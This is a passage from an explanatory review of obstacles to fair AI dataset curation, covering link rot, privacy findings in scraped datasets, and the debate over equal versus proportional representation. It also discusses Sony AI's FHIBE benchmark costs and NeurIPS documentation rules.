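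Under the law as of 2025, releasing links instead of images reduced one legal risk for curators but could still leave them facing others. Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a link-only dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed résumés and that the dataset's automatic face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. They concluded that any large scraped dataset may contain personal data in the legal sense, so privacy laws may impose duties on both its curators and its users. Exemptions for "publicly available" information give curators some relief, but Hong and colleagues argue for limiting them. Copyright questions also remain. CommonPool's license covers the links and captions but not the images, which each user has to download separately.

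### How legal caution can unbalance a dataset

Some participants stored only image URLs because they feared violating copyright. *Theia* (2026) describes the same choice in Incidents1M, a collection of images of disasters and other incidents, whose creators shared links because of copyright and bandwidth.

Many of the links later stop working. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) checked 24 datasets with more than 270 million addresses in total and found that over 20 percent of the content was gone. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* reported a loss of about 10 percent for LAION-5B in 2023. In *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar tried 1,004,277 links from the 2024 version and retrieved 464,161 images, or 46 percent.

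These figures do not show a clear trend, because the researchers used different samples and methods. A failed download also doesn't prove that an image has disappeared, since some websites block automated requests. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports more success with DataComp, where 76 percent of the 372 million links tested returned a file. However, only about 40 percent of the links yielded a usable image, mostly because many files were too small for the project.

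It is harder to tell whether such losses upset a dataset's balance. In the LAION-5B sample, 45 percent of the links in the English part worked, compared with 47 percent in the multilingual part. A dataset can evidently lose more than half of its images with little change in the proportions of these two parts. But that comparison doesn't measure the balance between groups of people, and later researchers can't count the faces in images that no longer load. A curator who recorded before release which group each image showed could compare the groups' failure rates.

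Replacing missing images can hide the effect of broken links, because it restores a dataset's size but not necessarily its composition. *Theia* collected 100,000 images from Incidents1M with a program that continued through the list of links until it had that many intact files. If links to images from one region fail twice as often as the rest, images from elsewhere will take their place.

The fear that starts this process need not be justified. Bronfenbrenner quotes the sociologist W. I. Thomas's principle that situations people define as real "are real in their consequences". A curator who wrongly believes that storing images is illegal will still end up with dead links. Better legal advice could therefore help some curators even if the law stayed the same. Money and academic credit also matter, because funders rarely pay for replacing lost images and the work earns little recognition.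 In this case, the nested levels help explain the dead links in a way that a flat list would not.

Distributing links instead of images also shifts responsibility to data subjects. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, told people who wanted to revoke their consent to ask the website hosting their data to delete it. Hong and colleagues describe a patient who found their own medical records through the dataset. One of its creators replied that the host was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images", so the patient had to persuade the host to act.

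### Equal groups or a mirror of the world

Even with money and good legal advice, curators would disagree about what to aim for. P3 expected fairness to "always be up for debate". P16 noted that societies now regard some things as unjust that they once accepted, such as criminalizing LGBT people, and expected further changes. Curators can revise or withdraw a dataset when the definition of fairness behind it goes out of date, but people who already downloaded it may keep using the old copy.

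One lasting dispute is whether a dataset should represent groups equally or in their real proportions. Supporters of equal representation argue that a model needs enough examples of every group to learn from, and a tester needs enough to detect failures. In a test set of 1,000 people that mirrors the population, a group that makes up 1 percent has ten members, so a single mistake changes the group's score by ten percentage points.

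P1 objected that a model has to work in a world that is itself unbalanced. A simple medical example involves balancing diagnoses rather than groups. Suppose a model is trained on scans from equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, then used in a clinic where one patient in 100 is sick. Unless its estimates are adjusted for this, a patient it gives a 90 percent chance of disease really has a chance of about 8 percent. Similarly, if a disease is more common in one group, a curator who equalizes the rates across groups removes a difference that doctors need to know about.

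Much of this conflict has a technical solution. Developers who know the real proportions can correct the model's estimates. They can also test on equal groups, report each group's result, and weight the results to find the overall accuracy in any population. Equal groups therefore seem better for test data, as long as the real proportions are on record. In training data, extra examples of a small group still leave less money for examples of the others.

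The disagreement over image generators is about values, so no statistical correction can settle it. If most surgeons in a country are men, a generator that mirrors this will mostly draw men when asked for a surgeon. Some people would call that accurate, while others would say it helps preserve the imbalance.

Scraped data neither represent groups equally nor mirror the world's population. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues retrieved faces from LAION-5B and found that 57 to 61 percent were men according to one program and more than 70 percent according to another. Men are about half of the world's population, so the dataset fails both standards. White people accounted for 50 to 60 percent of the faces. The researchers took 16 percent as balanced, which is roughly an equal share for each of six racial categories and so assumes the equal-representation view. The racial figures are rough, since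 one of the programs had identified race correctly only 68 percent of the time on a standard test. Still, anyone who wants a dataset that mirrors the world has to build it deliberately.

Curators also have to decide which population a dataset should represent. A dataset that reflects a country's population would differ from one that reflects a company's customers or everyone on Earth, and whoever pays for the dataset usually chooses. P21 said that a small elite of universities with close ties to industry created most of the datasets that researchers use. P2 thought Western perspectives had dominated the study of algorithmic fairness, and P16 objected that a few companies were free to define what is fair.

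Curators also have power over data workers and data subjects. P10 saw "a particular kind of colonial impulse" in the urge to gather data as cheaply as possible at the expense of data subjects. P8 described how a single institution may collect data from marginalized regions and take the credit, while the people there gain no reputation or other benefits. Those people have less reason to contribute to the next dataset, which makes the data collectors P12 was looking for even harder to find.

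## What the authors recommended, and how it has fared since 2024

Zhao and colleagues prioritize changes to institutions over advice to individuals. A new funding policy or conference rule could help many curators at once, whereas advice adds to the work of those who already care about fairness. Their detailed list, in an appendix, therefore starts with recommendations at the level of society and ends with those for the phases of the dataset lifecycle.

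The recommendations are less focused on institutions than their order suggests. The first item under society is advice to curators to update their datasets as ideas of fairness change, and most of the lifecycle advice is also for curators. The appendix has no entry for lack of money, although the main text includes a recommendation that funders pay for maintenance as well as modeling research.

### Who would have to act and pay

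Zhao and colleagues rarely say who would pay for their proposals, so the last column below lists the likeliest payers.

| Dimension | Recommendation | Who would have to act | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Flexible category schemes, with both self-reported and third-party labels | Curators | The project, through extra labeling |
| Process | Pay of at least the local minimum wage | Curators, vendors and legislators | The project's funder |
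| Process | Scorecards that rate vendors on transparency and ethics | Researchers across the discipline | Conferences or universities |
| Process | Shared guidance on the law | Conferences, universities or legal experts | The same institutions |
| Release | Funded upkeep | Research funders | Research funders |
| Release | Registered access and permanent identifiers | Curators and data repositories | Repositories |

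A flexible category scheme can record both how people describe themselves and how annotators see them. Later users can choose the label that suits their question. But the scheme can't supply information that nobody collected, so it would not have helped P1, whose medical records listed only two genders.

The minimum wage is a low standard, and P29 had wanted to pay more. Zhao and colleagues also tell curators to put transparency clauses in their contracts and audit vendors, but a doctoral student with a small budget has little bargaining power. Vendor scorecards are more promising because a public scorecard could give vendors a reason to disclose pay and working conditions to everyone.

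Zhao and colleagues want conferences to include legal risks in their ethics reviews, which would help curators who can't afford a lawyer. But a conference review would come too late for someone like P5, who discovered a legal obstacle only after doing the work. Guidance that curators can read before they start would prevent more wasted work.

Registered access requires people to identify themselves before downloading a dataset, as users of the image collection ImageNet must. The curator can then contact them about errors or misuse, but can't track any copies they pass on. Registration also makes the data slightly less open, and participants considered openness part of a fair release. Permanent identifiers make it easier to tell which dataset a paper used without making the data less open, but they don't help curators find users who publish nothing.

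### Pre-registration, watchdogs and reserve data

Social scientists often register their hypotheses and methods publicly before an experiment. Zhao and colleagues suggest that curators similarly explain their design choices before they collect data. The main aim is to make curators think about their biases, but outsiders could also compare the finished dataset with the plan. If the IKEA Assembly team had registered a plan to film equal numbers of men and women, readers could have seen how far recruitment fell short. Plans can change for good reasons, so a registry would need to let curators record and explain revisions.

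To discourage ethics washing, the authors propose watchdogs like those that monitor companies' environmental claims. A watchdog could check a specific promise, such as a minimum rate of pay, if the company opened its records, but it could do little with a general statement that the company values fairness. It would also need funding from someone other than the companies it monitors, and the authors don't suggest a source.

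Their most practical proposal is to keep some of the collected data in reserve to replace items that disappear. But a reserve made of links would shrink too. If 30 percent of a group's links are likely to fail, a curator who wants to keep 500 images has to collect about 714 (500 / 0.7), or 43 percent more. Storing copies of the reserve avoids this, but brings back the copyright worries that led curators to use links.

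### Sony AI's own attempt

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a project that faced many of the same obstacles. Developers can use the dataset to test computer vision models for bias. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Sony AI released it in November 2025, when the article appeared in *Nature*.

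Four of the article's authors (Alice Xiang, Jerone Andrews, Dora Zhao and Morgan Klaus Scheuerman) also worked on the interview study, but FHIBE did not result from that study and is better seen as a parallel test of what a well-funded team could do. Its data collection began after 23 April 2023, months before the first interview, and the article does not cite the study.

It adopted several of the recommended practices. People reported their own pronouns, ancestry and other characteristics. Quality checkers could add a different label for something visible, such as eye color, but could not overwrite the person's answer. Vendors had to report their minimum pay rates for each task and region, information that P12 had been unable to get from a vendor. Xiang and colleagues compared these rates with local minimum wages.

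Median pay for the people in the images was 12 times the applicable minimum wage, based on the estimated time the task took. Payments for a short task could still be small. Sony paid the vendors an average of $10.75 per image.

Anyone in the dataset can withdraw consent at any time and keep their payment. Sony will then try to replace the image with one of a person with similar characteristics, such as pronoun, age group and ancestry. Users have to register with an email address, which lets Sony notify them of a withdrawal. The terms of use require them to delete the withdrawn data, but it is much harder to check whether they do.

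### What each image cost

Sony bought 28,703 images for almost $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was $758,500, or roughly $73.50 for each of the 10,318 images released. This excludes the time of the 25 people who built FHIBE over two to three years, some of whom worked part-time or for only part of the project.

A second project could reuse some of the software and legal work. But buying the images alone cost about $30 for each one released, because Sony discarded almost two-thirds of what it bought.

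GeoDE, a geographically diverse dataset for recognizing objects, cost $1.08 per image for 61,940 images, again excluding researchers' time. Zhao and colleagues mention leaving people out of a dataset as one way to reduce legal risk. The comparison suggests that this can also save a lot of money, but a dataset without people can't be used to test face detection.

FHIBE's methods would be far too expensive for the largest training datasets. At $10.75 each, the 12.8 billion images in DataComp CommonPool would cost about $138 billion. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data ethically at the scale of training datasets needs further research. For now, the cost of FHIBE's methods supports P12 and P13's choice to build small evaluation datasets.

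### What the vendors delivered

In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang said the team initially thought creating the dataset "wouldn't be that big of a deal". Its requirements turned out to be much more complicated than anything the vendors had dealt with, and Sony had to build its own system of quality checks.

| | Images |
|---|---|
| Bought from three vendors | 28,703 |
| Rejected for poor quality or not meeting the specifications | 6,868 |
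| Rejected for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed as suspicious | 3,848 |
| Other removals, by subtraction | 1,814 |
| Released | 10,318 |

The article explains only a small part of the 1,814 other removals. The problems with forms are the most worrying for other curators. Vendors had explicit instructions to obtain signed consent and copyright agreements, yet one image in five failed this requirement. A curator who relied on the vendor's word could have published thousands of images without proper permission.

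The suspicious images may have come from someone other than the person shown. Some people may have taken photographs from the web and submitted them for money. An automated search for copies online led to the removal of 321 images, but 62 percent of its matches were false alarms. Reviewers identified the rest by hand, for example by noticing a landmark that contradicted the stated location.

They then searched more thoroughly for a random sample of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online, or 3.5 percent. At that rate, about 57 of the 1,617 people they did not sample would also be online. People can submit their own photographs after posting them online, so not all of these cases would be fraud.

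Xiang and colleagues suspect that treating contributors fairly made fraud more attractive. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pretend to belong to those groups. Tying pay to the local minimum wage may also have encouraged people to claim they lived in richer countries. This explanation fits the removed images, which were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin or European, American or Oceanian ancestry. It is plausible but unproven, since nobody knows who submitted the images or why. If it is right, a curator who raises pay also has to budget for more checking.

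The project avoided some language problems by requiring participants to answer at least two of three English questions correctly. This made participants more likely to understand the consent form, but it excluded people who don't know English. Zhao and colleagues recommend including people who can translate and who understand the project, which would cost more but exclude fewer people.

### How much diversity the money bought

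FHIBE reverses the usual geographical imbalance. About 45 percent of its images are from Africa and 41 percent from Asia and Oceania, compared with 10 percent from Europe and North America combined. However, most are from lower-middle-income economies, and only 0.3 percent are from low-income ones.

The gaps are larger when several characteristics are combined. FHIBE has six pronoun categories, five age groups, 20 ancestry subregions and six skin tones, which makes 3,600 possible combinations. It contains 1,234 of them, though some of the missing ones must be rare in the world too. The combinations that do appear have between one and 1,129 images each. The median is nine images, and for one of their main comparisons Xiang and colleagues considered only groups with at least ten people. These gaps support P18's claim that complete diversity is impossible, since they remained even though the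 project had far more money than most curators have.

FHIBE's detailed labels can also help explain why fairness datasets give different results. When Xiang and colleagues tested programs that detect people in images, the programs were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, an older fairness dataset. They found that one of the programs did better when more of a person's body was visible, and that among FHIBE images with many visible body points, there was no significant difference between skin tones. Using only some of the images makes a real difference harder to detect, but the result is still a warning that even if P12 had found another fair dataset for comparison, the two might have given different results because of something like pose.

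FHIBE also has less visual variety than scraped datasets. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is higher when images differ more. FHIBE scored about 70, compared with 29 and 42 for two other datasets collected with consent and between 86 and 151 for three collected without it. FHIBE's subjects tend to be near the center of the picture and close to the camera. This probably helps explain why models often did better on FHIBE than on scraped images, so a good result on FHIBE may overstate how well a model works elsewhere.

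The terms of use forbid training models on FHIBE, except for tools that reduce bias. This keeps the test images out of training data and makes it harder to misuse the sensitive labels, for instance to build a program that guesses people's race. It also means developers who find a bias must look elsewhere for the data to fix it.

### New rules at NeurIPS

Conferences can change what researchers do without paying for it, because researchers want their papers accepted. Dataset documentation at NeurIPS had plenty of room for improvement. In the final round of their audit, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the documentation of 30 datasets from 2021 to 2023 with 18 minimum standards. The best-documented dataset met 86 percent of the standards and the worst met 39 percent. None had a statement about the authors' positionality or an estimate of the environmental footprint of creating the dataset.

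The share of datasets with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2023. With about ten datasets per year, this is weak evidence of a decline, but there was no sign of progress either. Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed a special reviewer for documentation, who would need about an hour per dataset. Covering the 1,995 papers submitted in 2025 could take up to about 2,000 hours of skilled work.

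NeurIPS relied more on software. From 2025, it required authors to ensure long-term access to their hosted datasets and describe them in Croissant, a machine-readable format. In *Raising the Bar for Dataset Submissions*, NeurIPS said many authors had once found Croissant burdensome, but data repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle now supported it.

*From Art to Science in AI Evaluations*, NeurIPS's review of the results, reports that more than 80 percent of accepted papers used one of four large repositories, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues had recommended. If a dataset is a list of links, however, the linked images can still go offline. Only 155 of 2,680 reviewers responded to a survey. Of those, 77 percent said the datasets were easy to access, and 11 percent had not looked at the data at all. Reviewers who skipped the data may also have been more likely to skip the survey.

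Few authors filled in Croissant's optional fields on responsible AI, which cover topics such as bias and data collection. Repositories could generate the basic description automatically, but authors had to write these answers themselves. Adoption seems to have depended more on how much work authors had to do than on whether a standard existed.

NeurIPS made a minimal set of these fields compulsory in its 2026 hosting guidelines. Authors must describe a dataset's limitations, biases, sensitive information, social impact and origins, and reviewers may reject a paper that leaves them out. This is the clearest advance since the interviews, though a vague sentence can still satisfy the requirement.

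The rules address a dataset's composition and release more than the process of making it. Authors must describe the people and platforms involved in collecting and labeling the data, but the minimal list doesn't include what those people were paid. It does include agreement scores between annotators where available, though several of the interviewed curators considered such scores misleading for subjective questions. Because authors submit the form with the finished dataset, it can't serve as pre-registration.

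### More detailed questions, and few answers

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) covers pay in much more detail. Its 143 indicators include whether a dataset's documentation mentions payment for training time, fees workers pay to withdraw their earnings, and ways of holding vendors accountable. The indicators could provide many of the questions for a vendor scorecard. All five authors were at Sony AI, and two of them, Scheuerman and Xiang, had worked on the interview study.

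They examined the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, grouping the indicators into broader categories such as consent and privacy. A dataset passed a category if its documentation mentioned at least one of that category's indicators. Even so, ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half of the datasets passed. Just over half of the crowdsourced datasets mentioned compensation, and very few of the 114 covered basic maintenance. Where documentation is missing, later users can't tell whether people were treated badly.

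Most datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings were scraped, and scraped datasets had almost no information on ethical matters. Common Voice is an exception among the large datasets, with over 30,000 hours of speech from volunteers. It suggests that asking people to contribute can work on a large scale, at least for short recordings. But the volunteers are unpaid, so this approach avoids FHIBE's costs only for curators who don't think fairness requires payment.

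### Reception of the taxonomy

The taxonomy itself seems to have had little influence. Hutiri and colleagues don't cite it, although the two papers share authors, and NeurIPS gave better software as the reason for its 2025 rules. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the taxonomy to a new dataset, extend it or dispute it.

Some later evidence agrees with parts of the taxonomy. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), another interview study, practitioners described unbalanced data, unclear definitions of fairness and restricted access to data from organizations such as banks. One said that existing data had too few women and people with dark skin, so the company had its own team to create and label more. These accounts make the corresponding entries more credible, especially for industry, where Zhao and colleagues had little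 evidence. They don't show whether sorting the obstacles by phase and level helps anyone overcome them.
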